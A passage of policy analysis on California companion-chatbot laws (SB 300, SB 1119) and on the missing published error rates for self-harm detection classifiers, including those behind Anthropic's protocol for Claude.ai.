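Later California bills haven't filled this gap. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2026), the follow-up bill SB 300 concerns sexual content and minors. LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* lists it as amending the law's section on protocols, which is separate from the section on annual reports.

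SB 1119, which the governor signed on September 10, 2026, makes each classifier error more consequential. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that it requires safety plans for chatbots and requires operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Companies could be liable if they fail to act, which gives them a reason to lower their thresholds and accept more false alarms. But they also have a reason to detect less, because the duty to alert parents arises only after the system detects something. Parents and regulators could not tell which a company had done without published error rates, and Lecher mentions no requirement to publish them.

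Anthropic has published a protocol on suicide and self-harm, of the kind SB 243 describes, that explains what its automated systems look for, when Claude.ai shows a helpline banner and which services the banner leads to. Anthropic says it regularly evaluates and updates these systems, but the protocol gives no sensitivity, precision, false-positive rate or test size.

A referral count from Claude.ai would also be hard to interpret, because its detection covers people working on fiction about suicide and people who want to help someone else.
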